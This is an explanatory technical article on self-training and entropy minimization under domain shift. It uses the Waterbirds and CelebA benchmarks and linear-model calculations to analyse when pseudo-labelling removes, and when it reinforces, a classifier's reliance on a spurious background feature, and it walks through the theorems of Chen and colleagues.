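# When self-training under domain shift removes a spurious feature and when it reinforces it

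## Spurious features, domain shift and self-training

Self-training is a way to improve a classifier with unlabelled data. The classifier predicts a label for each new example, then trains on those predictions as if they were correct. Researchers use it where labels are expensive, especially when a classifier trained on one kind of data has to work on another. Sometimes self-training corrects the original classifier's reliance on a feature that was correlated with the label only in the original training data, and sometimes it makes that reliance worse.

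### Birds and their backgrounds

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in the training images 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by relying mostly on the background. The benchmark is still in use. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a harsher variant in which the training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

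The shape and plumage of the bird are a *signal feature*, which predicts the label wherever the picture comes from. Some papers call this a core, invariant or stable feature. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but predicts it differently or not at all elsewhere. A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the sizes of the four groups in Waterbirds: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate.

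Average accuracy can hide the problem almost completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to convergence, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the images. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Every group makes up at least 11% of the test images, so without the reweighting, the same network cannot have scored above about 95.6% on them.

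The *source domain* is the distribution that supplies labelled training data, here the skewed training images. The *target domain* is the new distribution, which supplies only unlabelled data; the evenly split test images can serve as the target here. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to train a classifier that works on the target. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution and the only difficulty is that labels are few. In *test-time adaptation*, a deployed model updates itself on incoming unlabelled test data, usually without access to the source data. *Initial target accuracy* is the source-trained classifier's accuracy on the target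 before any adaptation.

Theoretical work strips the picture down to two sets of numbers. In the model of Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, an input x consists of a signal part x₁ and a spurious part x₂, and a linear classifier computes the score

s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and predicts one class if s is positive and the other if it is negative. For the birds, w₂ is the weight on the background. In the target domain x₂ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and has no connection with the label or with x₁. Garg and colleagues use nearly the same target model and also specify a source, in which every spurious coordinate simply equals the label.

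Three quantities describe how hard the target is. The *margin* γ is the distance from the decision boundary to a class's mean along the signal feature, so the two classes are centered at +γ and −γ. Some papers instead use "margin" for the distance from the boundary to individual data points. The *spurious variance* σ_sp² is the variance of the spurious feature in the target domain. The *spurious spread* σ is the standard deviation that this feature adds to the score. With one spurious feature of weight w₂, it equals |w₂|·σ_sp, so a weight of 0.3 on a background feature with standard deviation 2 gives a spread of 0.6. Self-training doesn't change the spurious variance, so it can alter the spread only by changing the weight.

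### What the background does in the target domain

The correlation between background and label can change in the target in different ways. The background may be *independent* of the label, as in the Waterbirds test set. It may be *still correlated* with the label in the original direction, perhaps less strongly. Or the correlation may be *reversed*, with most waterbirds on land. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of birds on their usual background and 75% of the others, and that the share of birds on their usual background is the same in both classes. Its initial target accuracy then depends heavily on which of these cases holds.

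| Target domain | Birds on their usual background | Initial target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Still correlated | 95% | 97.8% |
| Independent | 50% | 87.0% |
| Reversed | 5% | 76.2% |

The best weight for the background also depends on the target domain. If the background is independent of the label there, the best weight is zero. If the two are still correlated as in the source, the background helps predict the label, so reducing its weight to zero may lower average accuracy even while it helps the worst group. If the correlation is reversed, the source-trained weight has the wrong sign, and the classifier with the highest average accuracy would treat water as evidence for a landbird.

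Most theorems about self-training and spurious features, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Garg and colleagues, assume that the spurious feature is independent of the label in the target data. Several benchmarks don't meet this assumption. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs and the benchmark most often used alongside Waterbirds. The usual task is to predict hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set and 6.8% in the test set, according to the counts in *Mind the GAP*, so the correlation is nearly the same in both. Sagawa and colleagues explain that they could balance the test groups only for Waterbirds, because it was the only dataset whose images they made themselves. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, treat the share of minority-group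 examples in the unlabelled data as a separate quantity, which can equal or differ from the share in the labelled data.

The face experiment of Chen and colleagues also has a reversed target, though less obviously. They swapped the usual CelebA task, so the network predicts gender and hair colour is the spurious feature. Their source contains 1,250 blond men and 1,749 non-blond women, and their target keeps CelebA's natural proportions. They correctly state that the perfect source correlation no longer holds in the target. However, about 94% of blond people in CelebA's training set are women, so blond hair indicates a man in the source and strongly indicates a woman in the target. Non-blond hair is only weakly related to gender in the target. The independence assumption of their theorem does not cover this reversal.

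### The self-training loop

The procedure itself is short.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled target images and record the class it predicts for each. These predictions are the *pseudo-labels*.
3. Train on the target images with the pseudo-labels in place of true labels.
4. Go back to step 2 with the updated classifier, for as many rounds as desired.

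Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, define one round of self-training as choosing, from all permitted models, the one with the lowest average loss on the current model's pseudo-labels. The current model is often called the teacher and the new one the student. Pseudo-labels can be hard (waterbird or landbird) or soft (70% waterbird). Many implementations drop the images on which the teacher is least confident; Kumar and colleagues drop a tenth of the images. Some implementations, including those in Garg and colleagues' experiments, also keep training on the labelled source data, so the source correlation continues to influence the model throughout.

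*Entropy minimization* uses no explicit labels. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log p summed over the classes, measures how undecided it is. For two classes it is 0.69 at fifty-fifty, 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.06 at 99%. Lowering the average entropy on target images therefore makes the model more confident in the classes it already favours. The best-known version for deployed models is *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalization layers, less than 1% of all its parameters. For a single image, putting all the probability on the favoured class trivially minimizes the entropy. *Tent* avoids this by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch, so that a change which sharpens one prediction also affects the others.

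Becoming more confident and training on one's own predictions sound like much the same thing, and in one precise setting they are identical. Chen and colleagues replace the entropy with a simpler function of similar shape, exp(−|s|), which is largest at the decision boundary and falls away on both sides. Entropy minimization then means lowering the average of exp(−|w·x|) over the target data. For pseudo-labelling, let w_t be the current weights and y = sign(w_t·x) the pseudo-label, and lower the average of exp(−y·(w·x)) instead. A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so at w = w_t the two objectives have the same gradient:

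−E[ exp(−|w_t·x|) · sign(w_t·x) · x ]

Both algorithms take a step against this gradient and rescale the weights to unit length, so they arrive at the same new weights. If the pseudo-labels are refreshed after each step, the same argument applies every time, and the two algorithms keep producing the same weights. This equivalence is Proposition 2.1 of the paper, and it means that a theorem about one method also applies to the other.

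The match depends on hard labels and on the exponential loss. With true entropy and the ordinary logistic loss, it is only approximate. For an image exactly on the boundary, the entropy has zero slope, but the logistic loss on a hard pseudo-label has a nonzero slope. With soft labels, the match fails. Kumar and colleagues show that a model already minimizes the logistic loss on its own soft predictions, so self-training on soft labels need not change the model.

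### When the student trains for longer

The identity also requires fresh pseudo-labels at every gradient step, but practitioners commonly train the student for many epochs (full passes through the data) before relabelling. For example, the teacher might narrowly classify a duck on a lawn as a landbird, and after a few steps the student's score for it might cross to the waterbird side. Entropy minimization would then push the score further towards "waterbird", while a stored pseudo-label would keep pushing it back towards "landbird" until the next relabelling.

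A student trained to completion on fixed pseudo-labels may end up as a copy of its teacher. Kumar and colleagues explain why for linear classifiers with no limit on the size of the weights. The teacher agrees with all of its own pseudo-labels, so multiplying its weights by a large constant brings the loss as low as it can go without changing any prediction. Regularization (a constraint or penalty that keeps the model simple) can rule that solution out. In their experiment on gradually rotated digits, self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with regularization and hard labels, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with soft labels. The shift in that experiment is a rotation with no spurious feature, so the result is evidence about whether the student departs from its teacher, but not about how it would treat a spurious feature such as an image background.

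*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies self-training in linear regression. Each round fits a new linear model, without a penalty, to the previous model's numerical predictions on fresh data. When there are at least as many samples as parameters, the fit copies the old coefficients exactly, so a weight on the background would not change. With fewer samples, each refit keeps only the part of the old coefficients that lies in the directions the new sample spans. In the paper's main example, this first removes noise left over from the original fit and later shrinks the signal too, so error falls and then rises. The coefficients last longest in directions where the data vary strongly. The paper's model contains no spurious feature, but the same algebra would seem to preserve a high-variance background as readily as a high-variance signal.

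However, long training between relabellings does not always matter. Chen and colleagues ran 200 rounds of self-training, each 50 epochs long, on simulated Gaussian data with an independent target, dropping low-confidence examples. Both self-training and entropy minimization raised target accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5% and reduced the two spurious weights from 0.33 to zero. Chen and colleagues rescaled the weights to unit length after every step, which blocks the copying solution, and their initial classifier was already very accurate.

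### Why removal is surprising

Neither objective has a term that refers to the background, and the algorithm is not given a list of spurious features. Chen and colleagues nonetheless prove that under certain conditions the spurious weight shrinks to zero, even when the learner receives only a rotated mixture of spurious and non-spurious features. In the same paper, they construct cases where the weight grows.

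The first pseudo-labels already contain the errors that the background causes. A network that gets 60% of the waterbirds on land right would label about 257 of the 642 such test images as landbirds for the next round. If the classifier in the table is applied to an independent target with equally many birds of each class, 62% of the images it labels "waterbird" have a water background, compared with 50% of the actual waterbirds. The classifier has thus given the pseudo-labelled data a correlation that the target lacks. This correlation is much weaker than in the source, where the figure is 95%, which leaves room for improvement, but a student can still fit these labels somewhat better by using the background.

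Confidence does not reliably show which labels to trust. Wang and colleagues justify entropy minimization partly by observing that, on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, more confident predictions are more often correct. But a classifier that relies on the background can be very confident and wrong about a duck on a lawn. The objective does not penalize this error, because exp(−|s|) has the same value for s and −s. A classifier that gets every image right therefore scores the same as one with every prediction reversed, and whether adaptation leads to the first or the second depends on the starting classifier. Tent failed when Wang and colleagues adapted a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, raising its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

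Co-training, an older method, shows conditions under which the errors would be harmless. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) considered web pages described in two ways, by the words on the page and by the words in the links that point to it. One classifier uses only the page and the other only the links, and each supplies labels for the other. Blum and Mitchell assume that either description is enough to identify the class, and that the two are independent given the class. Among pages of the same class, the link classifier's mistakes are then unrelated to the text of the page, so they act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels, which many learning algorithms can average away. Under these assumptions, Blum and Mitchell prove that unlabelled data can raise even a weak initial predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy, provided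 the class is learnable from randomly corrupted labels.

The bird problem in an independent target satisfies the independence condition, since bird and background are unrelated within each class. It fails the other conditions because the background alone cannot identify a bird in the target, and the learner is not told which parts of the image are bird and which are background. A single classifier uses both, makes mistakes where the background is misleading, and then trains on images where the same background is still visible.

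## How one update changes the weight on a spurious feature

Training on pseudo-labels can raise or lower the weight on the background, depending largely on how often the background determines the label. In the linear model of Chen and colleagues, we can calculate the effect of a single update exactly. The score is again s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, the loss is exp(−|s|), and the background x₂ is unrelated to the bird in the target domain. Let μ = w₁·x₁ be the signal part of the score. A positive μ means that the bird itself moves the score toward "waterbird".

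### One duck on two backgrounds

Suppose first that the background takes only two values, +1 for water and −1 for land, and that its weight w₂ is 0.5. If an image has pseudo-label y (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird), a gradient step on that image changes w₂ by the step size times

exp(−|s|) · y · x₂

A duck with μ = 1.5 scores 2.0 on water and 1.0 on land, so the classifier labels it "waterbird" both times. The image on water contributes +0.135 to the change in w₂, because the label and background agree. The image on land contributes −0.368, because they disagree. If the two backgrounds are equally common, the average change is −0.116 and the weight falls. The image on land has more influence because its score is closer to zero, where the loss is steeper.

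If reeds hide most of the duck, its shape contributes only μ = 0.3 to the score. The classifier then scores the duck 0.8 on water and labels it "waterbird", but scores it −0.2 on land and labels it "landbird". The contributions to the weight update are +0.449 and +0.819, both positive. The background determines the label in both cases, so training on that label strengthens the link between background and label.

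The fall in w₂ in the first case depends on the backgrounds being equally common. If more than 73% of the ducks with μ = 1.5 appear on water, and landbirds appear on land at the same rate, the images whose background matches the bird outweigh the rest and w₂ rises. Self-training can therefore increase the weight on the background even when every pseudo-label is correct, if bird and background are still correlated in the target as they were in the source. The rest of the calculation assumes they are independent in the target.

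### Averaging over the background

In the model of Chen and colleagues the background follows a Gaussian distribution, so for a given bird the score is μ plus Gaussian noise z, whose standard deviation is the spurious spread σ. They define the loss averaged over that noise, and its rate of change as the spread increases:

g_σ(μ) = E[ exp(−|μ + z|) ]

q_σ(μ) = ∂g_σ(μ)/∂σ

Gradient descent lowers the loss, and where q is positive, a smaller spread means a lower loss. The bird therefore helps shrink the background weight where q is positive and helps increase it where q is negative. For a spread of 0.5, the values are as follows.

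| Signal part μ | Loss with no background, exp(−\|μ\|) | Average loss g | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.600 | −0.18 |
| 0.76 | 0.468 | 0.501 | about 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.252 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | +0.03 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | +0.00003 |

Both functions are symmetric, so landbirds with negative μ give the same values.

The sign depends on the shape of the loss, two convex curves that meet in a sharp peak at zero. At μ = 1.5, noise that moves the score 0.5 towards the boundary adds 0.145 to the loss, while noise that moves it 0.5 away removes only 0.088. The noise therefore raises the loss on average, as Jensen's inequality implies for a convex function, and removing it lowers the loss. At μ = 0, a move of 0.5 in either direction reduces the loss from 1 to 0.607, so more noise lowers the loss. In between, some backgrounds push the score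 across the peak and others do not, and the two effects cancel near μ = 0.76.

An identity makes this exact:

∂g/∂σ = σ · ∂²g/∂μ²

To derive it, write the noise as z = σξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian variable, and let ℓ be the loss. Differentiating with respect to σ gives q = E[ξ·ℓ′(μ + σξ)]. Stein's identity, E[ξ·h(ξ)] = E[h′(ξ)], turns this into σ·E[ℓ″(μ + σξ)], which is σ times the curvature of g. The same equation describes heat spreading along a rod, where peaks in temperature cool and dips warm up, with g as temperature, μ as position and σ²/2 as time.

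The curvature has two parts. Away from zero, the second derivative of exp(−|s|) is exp(−|s|) itself. At zero the slope jumps from +1 to −1, which contributes −2 times the probability density of the score at that point. Therefore

q_σ(μ) = σ · [ g_σ(μ) − 2·φ_σ(μ) ]

where φ_σ(μ) is the density at the decision boundary of the scores that this bird gets on different backgrounds. This is a rearrangement of a formula in the appendix of Chen and colleagues. At μ = 0 and σ = 0.5 it gives 0.5 × (0.699 − 1.596) = −0.45.

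### From one bird to the whole target

The loss over the target domain is the average of g_σ(μ) over all the birds, so its derivative with respect to the spread is the average of q. With one spurious feature, σ = |w₂|·σ_sp, and a gradient step of size η multiplies the spurious weight by

1 − η · σ_sp² · E[q] / σ

The step shrinks the weight if q averages above zero over the target and η is small enough not to overshoot, and increases it if q averages below zero. With several spurious features, the gradient is E[q]·Σ₂w₂/σ, where Σ₂ is their covariance matrix, and the sign of E[q] again determines whether a small step makes the vector w₂ shorter or longer. (Chen and colleagues print a factor of 2 in place of 1/σ, which doesn't affect the sign because both are positive.) For a given average of q and a given spread, a larger spurious variance speeds up the change in either direction.

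Averaging the formula for q gives a second way to state the criterion:

E[q] = σ · ( L − 2·p₀ )

Here L is the average loss on the target, and p₀ is the density of all target scores at the decision boundary. The step shrinks the background weight when L > 2p₀. A low density at the boundary does not guarantee this, because the average loss may be even lower. So the common explanation of entropy minimization, that it moves the decision boundary into regions with little data, is not enough to show that the background weight shrinks.

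If the signal contributes to the score, a small gradient step always increases the signal weight w₁, because g falls as μ moves away from zero in either direction. Chen and colleagues prove this in a separate lemma.

The change also reinforces itself. The quantity q changes sign when |μ| is about 1.30 for a spread of 1, 0.76 for a spread of 0.5 and 0.45 for a spread of 0.25. As the background weight falls, the band of birds that help raise it narrows, and as the signal weight grows, more birds move out of the band. When the background weight rises at the expense of the signal weight, the band widens and more birds move into it.

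### Two ways to fail

Chen and colleagues give two examples in which the spurious weight grows. In their Example 3.1, the classifier does not use the signal, so w₁ = 0 and every bird has μ = 0. The pseudo-label then depends only on the background. The average loss falls from 0.70 at a spread of 0.5 to 0.52 at a spread of 1 and 0.34 at a spread of 2, so gradient descent keeps increasing |w₂|. The signal weight stays at zero because the pseudo-labels are unrelated to the bird and the gradient with respect to w₁ averages to zero. If the algorithm rescales the weights to unit length, all the weight is on the background from the start and stays there.

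This classifier is right only half the time on the target, so Chen and colleagues consider the case unrealistic. Their Example 3.2 shows that even a low initial loss does not guarantee that self-training removes the spurious feature. In that example, the classifier labels most of the birds correctly with extreme confidence and assigns near-even probabilities to a small minority. The confidently classified birds contribute almost no gradient, so the minority determines how the background weight changes.

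As an example, let w₁ = 0.866 and w₂ = 0.5, which gives (w₁, w₂) unit length, and let σ_sp = 1, so that the spread is 0.5. In two possible target domains, the signal points to the right class for 95% of the birds and is absent (μ = 0) for the other 5%. The domains differ only in how strong the signal is for the 95%.

| Target domain | Initial target accuracy | Average q | Spurious weight before rescaling |
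|---|---|---|---|
| 95% at \|μ\| = 10, 5% at 0 | 97.5% | −0.022 | grows |
| 95% at \|μ\| = 1.5, 5% at 0 | 97.4% | +0.089 | shrinks |

The undecided birds contribute 0.05 × (−0.448) = −0.022 in each case. The birds at 1.5 contribute 0.95 × 0.117 = +0.111, which outweighs this, while the birds at 10 contribute only about +0.00002. Balancing one undecided bird takes about four birds at 1.5 or around 17,000 at 10. With this 95-to-5 split, the spurious weight shrinks if the confident birds lie between about 0.8 and 3.2, and grows otherwise.

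Initial accuracy alone therefore does not determine the direction of the update. The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but the background weight grows in the one whose correct predictions are more confident. That classifier also has the lower average loss, 0.035 compared with 0.275. Shrinking the background weight requires many birds that the signal classifies correctly but not by a wide margin, so that an unhelpful background still noticeably changes the loss.

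Confident examples also lose influence under the ordinary entropy loss. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, call this "reward collapse" and plot the gradient falling to zero as the predicted probability approaches 1. They rescaled the gradient to give confident examples more influence and compared the result with standard entropy minimization on image classifiers adapting to corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 43.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 53.1% to 54.0% for a vision transformer. These results suggest that confident examples carry useful information that entropy minimization leaves unused. The images did not have misleading backgrounds, so the experiment does not show whether the same change would help remove a spurious feature.

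### Rescaling and the ratio of the weights

The criterion so far covers only the gradient step. After that step, Chen and colleagues rescale the weights to unit length, because the algorithm could otherwise keep lowering the loss by enlarging both weights by the same factor, which doesn't change any prediction.

For the same reason, the size of w₂ alone is a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on the background. A weight of 0.5 has a large effect on the predictions when the signal weight is 0.1 and almost none when it is 50. With one signal feature and one spurious feature, the predictions depend only on the ratio of the two weights and the sign of w₁. Rescaling preserves this ratio and makes w₂ fall whenever the ratio falls.

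Garg and colleagues write out the resulting condition for their version of the model. Each gradient step multiplies the signal weight by one factor and the spurious weight by another, and reliance on the background increases only if the spurious weight has the larger factor. Reliance falls whenever the average of q is positive, but does not necessarily rise when the average is negative, because the signal weight grows in either case.

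The example with 95% confident birds shows the difference. The table gives the weights after one gradient step from w₁ = 0.866 and w₂ = 0.5. The step size is 1, chosen to be large so that the changes are visible. The table also includes a case with the confident birds at 4.

| Position of the confident 95% | w₁ after the step | w₂ after the step | w₂ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|μ\| = 1.5 | 1.278 | 0.411 | 0.306 |
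| \|μ\| = 4 | 0.957 | 0.513 | 0.472 |
| \|μ\| = 10 | 0.867 | 0.522 | 0.516 |

With the confident birds at 4, q averages below zero and the gradient step increases the spurious weight w₂ from 0.500 to 0.513. But the signal weight grows by about 11%, so w₂ is 0.472 after rescaling. From these starting weights, reliance on the background rises only when the confident birds lie beyond about 5.3, rather than 3.2. Even at 1.5, where the gradient step shrinks w₂ directly, more than half of the final reduction comes from growth in the signal weight.

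Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, analyse self-training without rescaling. Their target has two Gaussian classes with the same amount of noise in every direction, so any direction at right angles to the line between the class means is useless for classification, much like a spurious feature. They show that the error depends only on the angle between the weights and that line, and therefore on the ratio of the useless weights to the signal weight. In a noiseless version of the model, gradient descent on exp(−|s|) never changes the useless weights. The classifier still approaches the best possible one because the signal weight keeps growing, though only logarithmically with the number of steps. With the squared error and hard pseudo-labels, the signal weight levels off and the useless weights continue to affect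 the error.

One of their losses, −s²/2, is derived from the squared error with soft pseudo-labels. It curves downward everywhere, so each step increases the useless weights as well as the signal weight. With a step size of 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and class means at distance 1 from the boundary, the useless weights grow by 10% per step and the signal weight by 20%, so the ratio of signal weight to useless weight rises by about 9% per step. This improvement depends on the noise being equal in all directions. If the variance of a background feature exceeded the squared margin plus the noise variance of the signal, the background weight would grow faster than the signal weight and eventually dominate.

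The numbers in the bird example also depend on the choice of loss. The true entropy has a rounded peak instead of a sharp one and is concave until |s| reaches about 1.54, where the classifier is 82% confident. With a spread of 0.5, birds at μ = 1.5 would therefore slightly increase the spurious weight instead of decreasing it. After rescaling, though, reliance on the background still falls when the confident birds are at 1.5 and rises when they are at 10.

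### Repeating the update

A single update shows which way the spurious weight moves, but not where it settles. If the confident birds start at 10 and the algorithm repeats the update in small steps with exp(−|s|), the spurious weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.79 and stops there. By then the signal weight has dropped far enough that the confident birds are at about 7, and their influence on the ratio is large enough to balance that of the undecided birds. Target accuracy stays at 97.5% throughout, because the confident birds are still much too far from the boundary for the background to change their labels. Monitoring accuracy alone would therefore not reveal that the classifier had come to rely more on the background.

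When the confident birds start at 1.5, the spurious weight falls to about 0.08 but does not reach zero, because of the group of birds at exactly μ = 0. As the spread shrinks, these birds' scores concentrate at the boundary, so the density p₀ there grows without limit while the average loss stays bounded. Eventually these birds, however few, stop the weight from falling further. To prove that the weight reaches zero, Chen and colleagues therefore have to assume that the signal is distributed smoothly, without such isolated clusters.

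## The proof that self-training can remove a spurious feature

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. Theorem 3.2 covers a single Gaussian signal feature and guarantees that the final classifier is the best possible. Theorem 3.1 allows many signal features with more varied distributions, but guarantees only that the weight on the spurious feature goes to zero. Both theorems assume the linear model and independent Gaussian background introduced earlier, but they assume nothing about the source domain, which affects the result only through the classifier trained on it.

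### One Gaussian signal feature

In the setting of Theorem 3.2, the signal feature has Gaussian noise around the two class means, +γ and −γ. Let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest and largest standard deviations found among the signal noise and the spurious features, and let R be the length to which the algorithm rescales the weights. The theorem requires the starting classifier's error on the target to be at most

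ρ = 1 − Φ( r(Rσ_max) / (Rσ_min) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and

r(σ) = σ² + σ·√( 2·ln( 4√2 / (√π·σ) ) )

for σ up to about 3.19, and 2σ² beyond that. Then, for a suitable step size, the length of the spurious weight vector falls below any chosen ε within O(log 1/ε) steps, and the signal weight rises to at least √(R² − ε²). (The paper describes σ_min and σ_max as eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which would make them variances, but the proof treats them as standard deviations.)

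A classifier's scores for waterbirds are Gaussian, with mean w₁γ and a standard deviation that combines the noise from the signal and the background. The error rate therefore depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A low error requires w₁γ to be large, and the bound ρ ensures that it is at least r(Rσ_max). Chen and colleagues then show that q_σ(μ), whose sign determines whether the spurious weight shrinks, is at least ¼·σ·exp(−|μ|) whenever |μ| is at least r(σ). The gradient step therefore shrinks the spurious weight. It also increases the signal weight, so w₁γ is still large enough at the next step and the argument repeats.

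Chen and colleagues say the source classifier must be "decently accurate", but the formula is more exact. If all the standard deviations are equal, the permitted error depends only on the total spread.

| Total spread | Initial error that the theorem permits | Error at which q changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.77% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0.58% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 13% |

The permitted error peaks at 0.77%, when the spread is about 0.53, so the source classifier must already label at least 99.2% of the target correctly. Unequal variances make the condition much harder to meet. If the background's standard deviation is twice that of the signal noise, the permitted error is at most about six in ten million.

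Much of this strictness comes from the function r, which is a convenient upper bound on the point where q turns positive. At a spread of 1, q turns positive at 1.30, but r(1) is 2.52. The last column of the table uses the exact crossing point instead of r, which allows errors 6 to 90 times as large.

### The general theorem

Theorem 3.1 replaces the single Gaussian signal with a mixture of K components, which could represent bird species or types of photograph. It assumes six conditions, most of which rule out a specific way self-training can fail.

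1. The spurious features are Gaussian in the target and independent of everything else. Independence excludes a target where most ducks still appear on water. The Gaussian shape means that the background affects the average loss only through the spurious spread σ.
2. Each component of the signal is α-log-concave and β-log-smooth along every direction. The second derivative of the logarithm of its density is at most −α everywhere, and its absolute value is at most β. A Gaussian with variance v satisfies both with α = β = 1/v. Log-concavity gives each component a single peak and limits its width, while log-smoothness stops it from being too narrow.
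3. The components are well separated from the boundary, in the sense that some classifier that ignores the background has an average loss of at most τκ. Here τ is the share of the rarest component and κ is a constant that depends on α and β. This excludes targets where the signal itself leaves too many birds undecided.
4. The signal weights of the starting classifier have length at least 1/2, out of a total length of 1. This excludes Example 3.1 from the previous section, where the classifier ignores the bird altogether.
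5. The squared spurious spread σ² is at most c·min{1, α/β², 1/β, |log β|/β} for a small constant c. This excludes classifiers whose labels often depend on the background, and it narrows the band of birds that push the background weight up.
6. The starting classifier also has an average loss of at most τκ.

If all six conditions hold, the average loss is a smooth function of the weights, and the step size is small enough, then the length of the spurious weight vector falls below ε within O(log 1/ε) steps.

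The conditions on shape and loss together exclude Example 3.2, in which a few undecided birds outweigh a large and very confident majority. Each component has only one peak, so a separate cluster of undecided birds must count as its own component. The limit on the loss is proportional to τ, so the average loss within every component, even the rarest, is at most κ, and no component can lie at the boundary.

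Chen and colleagues suggest c = 0.03 for the limit on the spread. For Gaussian components with variance 1, the last term in the minimum is zero, which would rule out any use of the background. That term is presumably a misprint for 1/(β·|log β|), which is closer to what the proof uses. Even without the term, 0.03 is too large in this case, because an inequality in Lemma B.4 holds only if σ² is below about 0.008.

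### Why the spurious weight shrinks

The average of q is hard to compute for a general mixture, so the proof compares two bounds. Let p(0) be the density at zero of μ, the signal part of the score. Zero is the middle of the band where birds increase the background weight.

First, a small loss implies a small p(0), because birds with scores near zero have a loss close to 1. If p(0) is small and the component has a single peak, its density must rise steeply as μ moves from zero towards the peak. Log-smoothness prevents the density from changing too abruptly, so there are many more birds at moderate scores than near zero. These moderately confident birds reduced the background weight the most in the earlier numerical examples.

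When α = β, the bounds on the upward and downward pushes are both proportional to σ·p(0) times a factor that grows as p(0) shrinks. This factor grows like p(0)^(−1/8) for the upward push and p(0)^(−1/4) for the downward push, so the downward push is larger when p(0) is small enough.

The remaining steps follow by induction. After each update the signal weight is no smaller, the spurious spread is no larger and the loss is lower, so the conditions still hold. Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the spurious weight, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If that fraction were 1%, reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.05 would take about 230 steps, and reducing it from 0.05 to 0.005 would take about 230 more.

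For Gaussian components with variance 1, the formulas in the appendix give a κ of about 10⁻¹². With two equally common components, the class means would have to lie about 29 standard deviations from the boundary for Theorem 3.1 to apply. Rescaling the data can roughly halve that figure, but no real image dataset is likely to come close. By the exact criterion in the previous section (average loss greater than twice the density of scores at the boundary), 1.3 standard deviations would be enough when the spurious spread is small. The difference comes from the proof technique, which at one point raises a factor of about 35 to the power 8β/α. The theorem is best read as a proof that removal happens under conditions of a certain kind, since its constants are of little use for judging how accurate or confident a classifier needs to be in practice.

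### Finite data

With a finite sample, the spurious weight does not go exactly to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that about 1/ε⁴ unlabelled examples are enough to bring it below ε with high probability and keep it there. The fourth power arises because the pull towards zero weakens as the weight shrinks. The proof tracks the gradient multiplied by the spurious weight, which is of order ε² when the weight is ε. Sampling error in this product is of order 1/√n for n examples and must be smaller than ε², so halving the remaining weight takes 16 times as many examples. The number of examples needed also grows in proportion to the number of features.

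This version of the theorem requires the spurious weight vector to start with length at most 0.5, which is stricter than the limit of about 0.87 under condition 4. The proof also has a small gap. It assumes the slope of the loss changes gradually, but the slope of exp(−|s|) jumps at zero. The gap can probably be closed, because a small change in the weights moves only a few images across the boundary.

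### A simulation outside both theorems

A conference reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper found it hard to tell which assumptions were essential and which were only technical. The Gaussian simulation mentioned earlier helps to answer this, because both spurious weights fell from 0.33 to zero in a setting where neither theorem applies.

The data have two signal features and two spurious ones, all with variance 1 within each class. In the source, each spurious feature has the same sign as the label in 90% of examples. In the target, each spurious feature is independent noise. Entropy minimization uses 10,000 new target examples in each epoch, and self-training uses 10,000 new ones in each round. Both methods start from 95.9% accuracy on the target.

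Both end at 97.5% accuracy, the best possible on these data, which corresponds to class means 1.96 standard deviations from the boundary. At a total spread of 1, Theorem 3.2 requires an error of at most 0.58%. Even the best possible classifier has an error of 2.5%, more than four times that limit, so no starting point could satisfy the theorem. The conditions of Theorem 3.1 fail too, because the squared spurious spread is about 0.22, well above the limit of 0.03, and the initial loss is about 0.25, when it must be below 10⁻¹². The conditions are therefore sufficient but far from necessary. The source classifiers in the paper's image experiments also fell well short of 99.2% target accuracy, and most of them still improved.

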